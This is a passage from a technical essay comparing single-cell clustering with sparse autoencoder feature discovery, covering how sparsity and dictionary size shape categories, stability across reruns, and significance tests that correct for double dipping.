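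This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed, as if the setting were too low for some and too high for others. The best value also depends on which features are tested. In the earlier study of first letters, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, though they warned against calling this optimal. That study used other autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

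Sparsity may also affect the results on dictionary size. The GPT-2 autoencoders of Leask and colleagues had between 35 and 44 active latents per token. If that is too few for GPT-2, some of the combinations they found may be due to having too few active latents rather than to the size of the dictionary. Varying both settings together would test this.

### How far the comparison with cells goes

In both fields, finer settings produce narrower categories, and the data alone don't determine which setting to use. A biologist can get "T cells" or "CD4 T cells" from the same tissue, and an interpretability researcher can get "starts with L" or "starts with a capital L" from the same network. A single setting is probably too coarse for some categories and too fine for others, so researchers in both fields have kept several levels at once.

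Absorption has no exact equivalent in ordinary clustering, where each cell belongs to exactly one cluster. If a program splits the T cells into CD4 and CD8 clusters, a biologist can recover the T cells by merging the two. If only the CD8 cells split off, nobody expects the remaining cluster to include them. But latents can overlap, so someone who sees a latent respond to "sun", "sand" and "silver" will reasonably expect it to respond to "short" as well, and the top-ranked examples won't show that it doesn't. To recover the full category, the researcher has to find every specific latent that has absorbed part of it, and each of those also represents something else.

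A larger autoencoder can also represent information that a smaller one left out altogether, as with "make sure", whereas raising $\gamma$ only divides the same cells into smaller groups. The additional latents can therefore represent something new or pieces of an old category, and usually they include some of both.

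## Stability: do the same categories return on a rerun?

The data don't determine how finely to divide them, so many analysts repeat the analysis and keep the settings whose categories return. A result is stable if the same categories return when someone reruns the analysis with another random seed or with some of the data left out. It is replicable, a stricter standard, if matching categories appear in data collected independently. Neither standard guarantees that the categories are real. For example, some droplets in a blood sample may each capture both a B cell and a T cell. These droplets contain the marker genes of both, so they can form a tight cluster that returns on every rerun, although no such cell exists in the blood.

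### Leaving out some of the cells

The program chooseR, which Patterson-Cross, Levine and Menon (2021) present in *Selecting single cell clustering parameter values using subsampling-based robustness metrics*, uses stability to choose a resolution. For each candidate resolution, it takes these steps:

1. It clusters all the cells to get reference clusters.
2. It draws 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the cells, and clusters every subset at the same resolution.
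3. For each pair of cells, it counts how often the two fall in the same cluster, as a share of the subsets that contain both. A pair appears together in about 64 of the 100 subsets. If the two cells share a cluster in 48 of these, their co-clustering frequency is 0.75, and chooseR sets the distance between them to 0.25.
4. It gives each cell a silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the cell's average distance to its own reference cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other one. A cell with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 0.875. A cell that is grouped with both clusters equally often scores about 0.
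5. It averages the scores within each cluster and computes the median over all clusters, with a 95% confidence interval.

chooseR takes the lower end of each of these intervals and uses the highest one as the threshold. Among the resolutions whose median is above this threshold, it recommends the one that gives the most clusters.

On about 11,000 blood cells, its recommended resolution for Seurat was 2, which gave 29 clusters. For a workflow that uses a neural network instead of principal components, the recommended resolution was 1.6, which gave 30 clusters that largely matched Seurat's. On mouse spinal cord neurons, the number of clusters was close to the published number of types, 43.

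Individual cluster scores may be more useful than the recommended resolution. In a smaller blood dataset, the recommended clustering merged two kinds of monocytes and mixed cytotoxic T cells with natural killer cells. Those clusters had low scores, so an analyst would know to look at them again.

Patterson-Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may over-cluster slightly, because it picks as many clusters as the threshold allows. The resolution it recommends also depends on how many cells one leaves out. For the blood cells, it was again 2 when each subset contained half the cells, but 4 when each contained a fifth. Von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability* that changing the data too much can destroy the structure one is looking for, while changing it too little makes any result look stable. Nobody has a good rule for how much to change it.

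Subsets can also agree because they share processing steps. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* (the fish forebrain) modified chooseR to repeat the normalization and principal component analysis for every subset. Otherwise, each subset would use variable genes and components computed from all the cells, including those it was meant to leave out.

### Changing only the seed

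Leiden processes cells in random order, so it can return different clusters from the same graph. scICE, a program from 2025, runs Leiden many times on one graph and scores how similar the results are, with 1 for identical clusterings. Its inconsistency coefficient is 1 divided by the average similarity. The default threshold is 1.005, so the average similarity must be at least about 0.995.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *scICER*, rebuilt scICE for Seurat users and tested both versions on the same 48 real and simulated datasets, with 2 to 20 clusters. The number of clusters that best matched the reference labels was among the stable ones in 41 datasets with scICE and in 44 with the new version. The best-matching number is therefore usually stable, but other numbers can be too, and which ones are stable depends on the normalization and the type of graph.

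A stable clustering can also be too coarse. In one dataset, six clusters were stable, but one of them combined different kinds of T cells, which separated when Yu, Xu and colleagues clustered them on their own. In pancreas cells from several technologies, nine clusters were stable after batch correction and matched the published types best. But five rare types, each less than 1% of the cells, were not cleanly separated, and on average each made up less than a quarter of the cells in the cluster that best matched it. Yu, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using stability to narrow the options, and marker genes and other biological knowledge to choose among them.

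Changing the seed tests only the algorithm's own randomness. Standard hierarchical clustering has none, so it would pass perfectly however poor its clusters were.

### Stable clusters without real groups

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) raised a more basic objection in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They studied algorithms that look for the grouping with the lowest value of some score, as k-means does with squared distances to the centres. If the algorithm always finds the best grouping and there are plenty of data, stability depends on whether a single grouping is best, not on whether the number of clusters is correct. When a single grouping is best, nearly every sample leads to it, so the result is stable. When the data are symmetric and several mirror-image groupings are equally good, which one the algorithm returns depends on chance, so the result is unstable.

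Suppose points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, so that there are no groups, and we ask k-means for two clusters. A vertical cut and a horizontal cut both give an average squared distance of 0.104 from each point to its cluster's center, and every other cut is worse. Which of the two we get depends on random variation in the sample. Two reruns will give the same cut about half the time, for an ARI near 1, and different cuts the other half, for an ARI near 0. The average will be about 0.5, which correctly suggests a problem with the clusters.

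If we stretch the square into a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, cutting across it gives an average squared distance of 0.167, and cutting lengthwise gives 0.354. K-means will therefore cut across it every time, and the ARI between reruns will approach 1 as the sample grows. But the rectangle contains no more groups than the square did, so a stable cut through a band of maturing cells is not good evidence for two cell types.

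Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which the points lie in two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, so the correct number of clusters is clearly two. With three clusters, k-means has to split one of the intervals. If both contain equally many points, it can split either, and this instability shows that three is too many. But if the second interval contains 51% of the points, splitting it gives a slightly lower mean squared distance to the cluster centers (0.823 against 0.843), so with enough data three clusters become stable.

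*Stability of K-Means Clustering*, by Rakhlin and Caponnetto, similarly shows that if there is a single best solution, k-means stays stable even when all the data are replaced with a new sample from the same source.

### When random starts help

Von Luxburg later argued that the objection depends partly on assuming an algorithm that always finds the best grouping. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a solution that small steps don't improve. If it has three centres for two well-separated groups, one group gets two of them, and the centres tend to stay in the groups where they started. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009) proved this for two bell-shaped groups on a line in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. With a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, two clusters are stable, but with three, k-means splits the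 first group about half the time and the second group otherwise. Random starts should therefore also make three clusters unstable in the example with 51% of the points.

This restores some of the case for stability, but only where well-separated groups exist. The rectangle has none, and random starts don't help there, because even if k-means starts with a nearly lengthwise cut, each step tilts the cut further until it runs across the rectangle. If the data do contain groups but the number of clusters is too small, the result can be stable or unstable. Von Luxburg also limits the conclusions to about 10 clusters, not 100, and leaves open whether they hold for algorithms very different from k-means. They may therefore not apply to cell atlases, which often have dozens of clusters and use Leiden.

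Von Luxburg calls a switch between different solutions "jumping" and a small shift in the borders of one solution "jittering". Jittering matters more when many points lie near a border. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that large instability of this kind means a border runs through a crowded region. But a border through a crowded region can also be stable, so instability is better evidence against a cluster than stability is for one.

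Jittering also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If 4% of points switch clusters between samples of 1,000 cells, about 0.4% will switch between samples of 100,000. A fixed stability threshold therefore gets easier to pass as datasets grow, even if the clusters are no more real.

### Training the same autoencoder again

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with another seed mostly tests for jumping. In the experiments below, the reruns used the same activations in the same order and differed only in the autoencoder's random starting weights. The same latents should therefore be more likely to return than if the text had also changed.

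Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, had only 30% of their latents in common. For the much smaller model Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42%. They then trained seven more for Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

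Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match. The average was about 0.75. About half of the latents (52%) returned in at least 95% of the runs, which they call stable, and 10% returned in at most 5%, which they call unstable. The average is comparable to Paulo and Belrose's figures because it is also the expected share of one run's latents that have a match in another run.

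In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in each of the other two runs.

| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner, similarity of at least 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 30% shared by two runs |
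| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Same rule | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 75% found in another run, on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 64% found in both other runs |

Several differences could explain the gap between 30% and 75%:

- **Matching rule.** Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match, which can only lower the share, but neither group reports by how much.
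- **Dictionary size.** Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. The evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues is mixed. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents hardly changed the share of stable latents in the middle of GPT-2, but at one layer of Pythia 160M it raised the share of unstable latents from 6% to 47%.
- **Model.** Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger models. But Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable latents in Gemma 2 2B than in GPT-2, which is much smaller.
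- **SAE type.** This probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups mainly used TopK, but it matters elsewhere. On GPT-2, a ReLU autoencoder of similar sparsity had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, although it explained less of the variance (83% instead of 89%). Earlier studies that found more than 90% of latents shared had used small ReLU autoencoders.

The two results are compatible, but nobody has changed these factors one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

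All three groups found that fewer latents return when more are active at once. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. At 256, most latents were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose the sparsity by stability. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that too few active latents produce mixed features, and that about 200 suited the models they studied. If that is right, the most stable setting may be one that mixes features in the same way on every run. But they studied different models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

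### Which latents return

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much the stable and unstable latents matter. They removed either some of the stable latents from the reconstruction or four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's original activations with the reconstruction, removing unstable latents also worsened its next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones did.

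Unstable latents often respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or "wr", while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "so as to" or "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

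A latent can have a convincing explanation and still not return on a rerun. Paulo and Belrose studied one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other run was only 0.10.

Unstable latents can be real features that are rare or contribute little. Training favors the directions that reduce the error most, so we expect runs to agree on those first. Similarly, a rare cell type can be hard to recover from a subset of the cells.

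Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Using crowding alone, they could tell a stable latent from an unstable one in 82% of pairs, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone and 87% using six measures together.

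Latents in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a crowded region leaves more room for different solutions. Matched latents responded to the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90), while the second-best matches did not (at most 0.03), which suggests that crowded latents were not simply matching a nearby direction by accident.

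### Different directions in the same subspace

If a latent doesn't return, the new run may have missed that part of the activation space or covered it with different directions. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). No similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

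Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of a run effectively occupied about 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main dimensions did. So although the individual latents changed between runs, they came from mostly the same subspace.

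They then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared at an average rate of only about 0.25, although the learned directions again formed a similar subspace across runs.

This shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all the unstable latents in GPT-2. The subspace in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane, taking up more than half of the available dimensions. Even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so the finding is less specific than it may sound.

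If the account is right, researchers can be fairly confident that the network uses a certain region of activation space without being able to list the features in it. Similarly, among the inhibitory neurons of CA1, the gradient between ivy and neurogliaform cells can be real and reproducible even if an algorithm divides it at an arbitrary point.

### Training for stability

Researchers have also tried to make autoencoders more stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tie each latent's direction to archetypes, which are weighted averages of real data points. This limits the directions that training can produce. They developed the method for image models, where a version of it found separate latents for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal autoencoders on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

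Other changes to training that improve stability also tend to make reconstruction less accurate. A variant trained to reconstruct the activations at several sparsity levels reduced the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 from 10% to 3%, but lowered the variance explained from 89.2% to 87.6%. Giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary little reduced instability too, but made the reconstruction much worse.

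Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this drawback by pooling latents from many runs. They removed near-duplicates, built an autoencoder from the 16,384 latents that returned most often, and trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder, and its explanations scored slightly higher. But during the brief training, some latents moved towards directions that return less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

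Stability is weak evidence that latents are real when the method enforces it, because agreement between runs is informative only to the extent that the runs could have disagreed. In the extreme case, using the same seed every time would produce identical latents. A shared seed has already caused confusion. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Another group had used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that success.

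Pooling is different, because the latents recurred across separate runs before anyone selected them. That recurrence is evidence of stability, but selecting the latents adds nothing to it. A fair measure of the pooled autoencoder's stability would require new runs that were not used in the selection.

Archetypes may still lead to better latents, since a direction close to real data is perhaps less likely to be an artifact of training. But the evidence for that has to come from a test whose result the constraint doesn't guarantee. One such test is whether the same latents return when the archetypes come from different images. Another is whether changing a latent alters the network's output in the expected way.

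## Statistical significance: is a split more than chance?

K-means splits an evenly filled rectangle of points at the same place on every rerun, so a stable split can still divide a single population. A significance test seems better suited to checking whether there are two populations, but the usual test assumes that the groups were chosen before anyone looked at the data, and clustering chooses them from the data. The test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that two clusters have the same average activity of a gene. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

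### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Suppose we measure one gene in 200 cells of the same type, and its activity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm cuts the cells at the median into 100 low and 100 high ones. The two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. Within each half the cells are also closer together than before, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

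$$t = \frac{1.6}{0.6\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}}} \approx 19$$

The p-value is below $10^{-40}$, although there is only one population. It is the probability of a difference of at least 1.6 between groups chosen without looking at the gene. But we chose the groups by cutting at the gene's median, which nearly always produces a difference of about 1.6. Measuring more cells makes the problem worse, because the difference stays at 1.6 while $t$ rises. With 20,000 cells, $t$ is about 190.

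This is double dipping, and it can also happen when the cut is less obvious. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes, all drawn from the same distribution, and divided them into two clusters with k-means. All five genes had small p-values for a difference between the clusters. The tutorials for Seurat and Monocle3 also cluster cells and test genes on the same data. Other researchers have listed this problem among the "grand challenges" of single-cell data science, according to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics.

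Luecken and Theis still consider the ranking of marker genes usable. The ranking helps an analyst who already believes in the clusters, but it can't show whether the clusters should exist, because some genes will rank highest for any set of clusters.

### Why splitting the cells doesn't help

Forming the groups on some of the cells and testing them on the rest does not solve this problem. With the bell curve, the first 100 cells give a cut-off near 0. To test the other 100, we have to sort them into groups, and we can only do that by checking whether their activity is above the cut-off. The two groups of new cells again differ by about 1.6.

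Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, confirmed this with simulated data with no groups. They clustered half of the points and gave each remaining point the label most common among its three nearest neighbours in the first half. Across 2,000 datasets, the p-values from the second half were still far too small.

Splitting the genes works better, because if we cluster cells on half of the genes and test the other half, no gene helps to define the groups it is tested on. But Neufeld and colleagues object that biologists want a p-value for every gene and the same clusters throughout. To test every gene this way, we have to cluster twice, on different genes, and the two sets of clusters may not match.

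### Comparing only datasets that give the same clusters

Gao, Bien and Witten use selective inference, which keeps the clusters but changes the comparison. They calculate how often the means would differ by at least the observed amount if the true means were equal, counting only datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. When we cut a dataset at the median, the halves are almost always about 1.6 apart, so a difference of 1.6 is no longer surprising.

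To make the calculation possible, the test holds the rest of the data fixed and moves the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres. It excludes from the comparison any distance at which the algorithm would not return these same clusters.

For example, take two clusters of 50 cells each, measured on two genes with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 1.60 apart. For groups chosen in advance, the probability of a distance of 1.60 or more is $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is the ordinary p-value. Suppose the algorithm returns these clusters only if they are at least 1.55 apart. The probability of a distance of 1.55 or more is $9.1 \times 10^{-14}$. The corrected p-value is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.14.

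One test of the method used 600 memory T cells that another laboratory had identified before sequencing. Hierarchical clustering, set to return three clusters, gave groups of 64, 428 and 108 cells. The ordinary p-value was below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters, but the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. This test is more convincing than a simulation because the cells had the ordinary variation of real cells. In a mixture of memory T cells, B cells and monocytes, the three clusters matched the three types almost exactly, and all the corrected p-values were below $10^{-27}$.

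The method is hard to use in most laboratories, however. It assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and Neufeld and colleagues found that it gave too many false positives on log-transformed counts. It also requires knowing how much gene expression varies within a cell type. Gao, Bien and Witten estimated this from 9,303 other memory T cells, but nobody has a comparable set of known cells for an unknown tissue. Each clustering algorithm also needs its own calculation, and Gao, Bien and Witten's covers hierarchical clustering, while most biologists use Louvain or Leiden. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) likewise notes that such p-values are usually hard to compute.

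The corrected test can also miss real differences. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, three pairs of clusters contained different species and looked clearly separate on a plot, but their corrected p-values were between 0.07 and 0.71. The clusters in each pair were only slightly further apart than they had to be for the algorithm to return them, so the corrected test had little power.

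### Splitting each count

Neufeld and colleagues divide the molecules instead of the cells or genes. Count splitting assigns each molecule to a training set or a test set by coin toss, so a count of 7 might become 4 and 3. Every cell appears in both sets, so the analyst can cluster the cells on their training counts and compare the clusters on the test counts without assigning any cell to a cluster a second time.

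This works only if the two parts are independent, apart from the cell's true activity. It is surprising that they can be, because they come from the same count. Suppose the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, the usual model for random sampling of molecules. The probability of $a$ training and $b$ test molecules is the probability of $a+b$ molecules in total, times the probability that the coin divides them that way:

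$$P(a,b) = e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^{a+b}}{(a+b)!} \times \frac{(a+b)!}{a!\,b!}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{a+b}$$

The factor $(a+b)!$ cancels, and the rest separates into a part with only $a$ and a part with only $b$:

$$P(a,b) = \left[e^{-\lambda/2}\,\frac{(\lambda/2)^a}{a!}\right] \times \left[e^{-\lambda/2}\,\frac{(\lambda/2)^b}{b!}\right]$$

Each bracket is a Poisson probability with mean $\lambda/2$. The joint probability is the product of the two, so the training count doesn't help predict the test count. If all cells belong to one population, those in the "high" cluster had high training counts by luck, and their test counts are no higher on average than those of the other cells.

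The Poisson distribution is the only one with this property. If every cell had exactly 10 molecules of a gene, 7 in the training set would always mean 3 in the test set. In general, the covariance between the two parts is a quarter of the difference between the count's variance and its mean. For Poisson counts the two are equal, but real counts usually vary more. With the variance $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$ from the section on normalization, the correlation works out to:

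$$\frac{\alpha\mu}{\alpha\mu + 2}$$

With an overdispersion $\alpha$ of 0.5, the training and test counts of a gene that averages 0.2 molecules per cell have a correlation of 0.05, which does little harm. For a gene that averages 10 molecules, the correlation is 0.71, so a cell with a high training count usually has a high test count too, and most of the double dipping returns. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the p-values were nearly correct when $\alpha\mu$, the overdispersion times the gene's mean count, was 0.1, and almost as bad as without splitting when it was 10. In their dataset of stem cells turning into heart muscle, most estimates of $\alpha\mu$ were below 1.

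Some of the extra variation may be real. A cell that happened to make a burst of a gene's mRNA shortly before sequencing has more of those molecules in both parts of the split data. Count splitting accounts for randomness in which molecules the chemistry captured, but not for variation that was already in the cell. Whether a cluster of cells with recent bursts is a false positive depends on what the biologist wants to find.

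A later version of the method handles overdispersed counts, but it requires knowing the overdispersion, and estimating that within a cell type requires knowing which cells belong to the type. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) concludes that such limits make this family of methods difficult to apply after clustering. Splitting the molecules in half also makes the clusters less accurate and roughly doubles the variance of the estimated differences. Neufeld and colleagues expect the method to work best on deeply sequenced cells.

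*Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) extends count splitting to topic models, which describe a cell as a mixture of several gene programmes instead of placing it in one cluster.

### Comparing with a synthetic population

Another approach is to keep the double dipping and measure the size of its effect. *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates a control dataset with only one cell type, then runs the same clustering and tests on the real and synthetic cells, so each gene gets two scores. If a gene separates the synthetic clusters as well as the real ones, its score in the real data is not evidence of two cell types.

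The control has to resemble the real data closely. *ClusterDE: a statistical software package* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the synthetic cells keep each gene's mean and variance and the rank correlations between genes, but not any gap between groups. To extend the first example, suppose the 200 cells form two tight groups centred on −0.95 and 0.95, so that the overall standard deviation is again 1. Testing one group against the other gives a $t$ of about 43. The synthetic control, a single bell curve of the same width, gives only 19 when we cut it in half. If the real cells instead formed one continuous band, both values would be about 19, and ClusterDE would report nothing.

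ClusterDE uses symmetry to decide how large the difference between the two scores has to be. Among genes that don't distinguish real types, the synthetic score should exceed the real one about as often as the reverse. If 200 genes have a real score at least 3 points above their synthetic score, and 8 genes have a synthetic score at least 3 points above their real score, then about 8 of the 200 are probably false, a false discovery rate of 4%. The program looks for a threshold that keeps this rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

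A biologist then has a list of trustworthy marker genes, which may be empty. ClusterDE doesn't say how the cells should be grouped instead.

### Adding artificial genes

The program recall uses a similar control to choose the number of clusters. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025) present it in *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing*. The preprint, *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (2024), calls it callback. "Knockoff" is the statistical term for an artificial variable that serves as a control, and researchers have also used knockoffs to test latents of sparse autoencoders. The program works as follows:

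1. For each real gene, it generates an artificial gene with a similar average and share of zeros, but assigns the values to cells without regard to type.
2. It puts the real and artificial genes in one table, then normalizes, computes principal components and clusters the cells.
3. For each pair of clusters, it tests every gene and compares each real gene with its artificial partner. If the real gene has a p-value of $10^{-12}$ and its partner has one of $10^{-4}$, the real gene is ahead by 8 on a logarithmic scale.
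4. It looks for a threshold at which the false discovery rate, estimated by the same symmetry argument, is at most 5%.
5. If any pair of clusters has no such threshold, it clusters all the cells again with fewer groups. It stops when every pair passes.

The artificial genes took part in the clustering too, so they had the same chance as the real ones to look like marker genes.

DenAdel and colleagues first simulated 1,000 cells of a single type. With default settings, Seurat divided them into four clusters, and recall found one. They then simulated 4,000 cells of three types, one of which made up 60% of the cells. Seurat split the largest type and again found four clusters, while recall found the correct three.

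These results show that the default settings can produce false clusters, but a simulated population of this kind is an easy test for the correction because the simulator, Splatter, varies each gene independently within a type. Real cells of one type differ in size, stress and stage of division, and each of these differences changes the expression of many genes together. If the clustering split cells by size, many real genes would differ between the clusters, and artificial genes that vary independently could not reproduce that pattern.

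The rule for reducing the number of clusters is also rather crude, because one unsupported split causes recall to regroup the whole dataset more coarsely, which may merge a rare type elsewhere with its neighbour. Since recall can only reduce the number of clusters, it misses any type that was not separate at the start. DenAdel and colleagues suggest starting with more clusters, though this makes the run longer. They also warn that recall doesn't correct for batches, so it may keep two clusters that differ only for technical reasons.

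### Asking whether a classifier can tell two clusters apart

*CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require any single gene to stand out. CHOIR first builds a tree of clusters by raising the resolution until the cells are clearly over-clustered. Within each large branch, it selects new variable genes and computes new components to detect differences that matter only among, say, neurons. It then moves up the tree from the smallest clusters, merging those it can't distinguish.

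For each pair of clusters, CHOIR trains a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the cells. The classifier predicts the cluster of each remaining cell. CHOIR repeats this 100 times by default, with the true labels and with shuffled ones. If the classifier isn't significantly more accurate with the true labels, CHOIR merges the two clusters.

This test isn't free of double dipping either. If we cut a single bell curve at its median, a classifier that sees the gene will sort nearly every cell correctly, but only about half when the labels are shuffled. Keeping some cells out of training doesn't help, because their labels came from the same clustering, as in the failed attempt to split the cells. *CHOIR: A principled approach to clustering single-cell data*, a blog post from 2025, points out that users can combine CHOIR with count splitting to reduce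 the problem.

CHOIR still did well on simulated cells. Sant and colleagues compared it with 14 other methods on 100 datasets, 25 of which contained a single population. Only CHOIR, SC3 and sc-SHC consistently avoided dividing that population. Five of the other methods always return at least two clusters, so they couldn't have passed. The result probably differs from the bell curve example because each dataset has 10,000 genes. A false cluster then depends a little on very many genes, so the classifier can learn little from any one of them. SC3 and sc-SHC sometimes merged true groups in the more complex datasets. When the researchers clustered each first-round cluster again, as many biologists do, only CHOIR and sc-SHC consistently avoided false splits.

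A method can avoid false splits by rarely splitting anything, so the researchers also tested the methods on data with many real groups. They used a published dataset of 190 cancer cell lines that another laboratory had pooled and sequenced together. A cell line is a population grown from one patient's tumour, so cells from two lines should never share a cluster. Of the six methods they compared here, only CHOIR separated all 190 lines. The others merged some lines at every setting they tried.

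CHOIR also split some of the lines. For two of these, a melanoma line and a breast cancer line, Sant and colleagues found the same split in larger datasets from other laboratories. In both lines, one cluster contained proliferating cells, with high activity of the genes *MKI67* and *PCNA*, and the other contained cells that were not proliferating. The split was therefore more than noise, but it separated two states of the same kind of cell.

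### Why corrected methods still disagree

DenAdel and colleagues ran recall, CHOIR and sc-SHC on 20 tissues from the mouse atlas Tabula Muris. The third program, by Grabski, Street and Irizarry, starts with all cells together and divides them only if the division is clearer than one would expect within a single population. All three are meant to prevent over-clustering, and all three received the same variable genes and principal components. On limb muscle, where the atlas has six hand-curated cell types, they gave these results in the preprint:

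| Program | Clusters | ARI with the curated types |
|---|---|---|
| recall | 6 | 0.97 |
| sc-SHC | 8 | 0.74 |
| CHOIR | 16 | 0.40 |

Across the 20 tissues, recall had the highest ARI in 17, sc-SHC in two and CHOIR in one. sc-SHC found only one cluster in several tissues, including the pancreas, which certainly contains more than one cell type.

Recall's win on this benchmark doesn't show that CHOIR over-clusters, because the benchmark counts any division within a curated type as an error, whether or not the cells differ. CHOIR came first in the comparison by Sant and colleagues, which rewards finer distinctions. Each group's program won that group's benchmark, but I don't think either group did anything wrong. They chose different standards for what a clustering should find.

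The programs also start from different clusterings. In this comparison, recall began at Seurat's default resolution of 0.8, so it could not return more clusters than that setting gave. CHOIR keeps dividing the cells until its own test indicates over-clustering, before merging any clusters.

Most importantly, a significant result means something different for each method, because each has its own null hypothesis:

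| Method | What it assumes if the split isn't real |
|---|---|
| Selective inference | The two clusters have the same true average |
| Count splitting | A gene's expected count doesn't depend on the cluster |
| ClusterDE | The cells form one population without a gap, with the same correlations between genes |
| recall | Real genes differ between the clusters no more than artificial ones |
| CHOIR | A classifier does no better with the true labels than with shuffled ones |

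Two clusters of 50 cells each might differ by only 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent genes. A test of any one gene would typically give a $t$ of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.14, so a method that looks for individual marker genes may well find none. Together, though, the 100 differences put the cluster centres 3 standard deviations apart, so an ideal classifier could sort about 93% of the cells correctly. A random forest trained on so few cells would do worse, but it might still do better than one trained on shuffled labels. CHOIR could then keep a split that recall removes, even if both methods applied their own criteria correctly.

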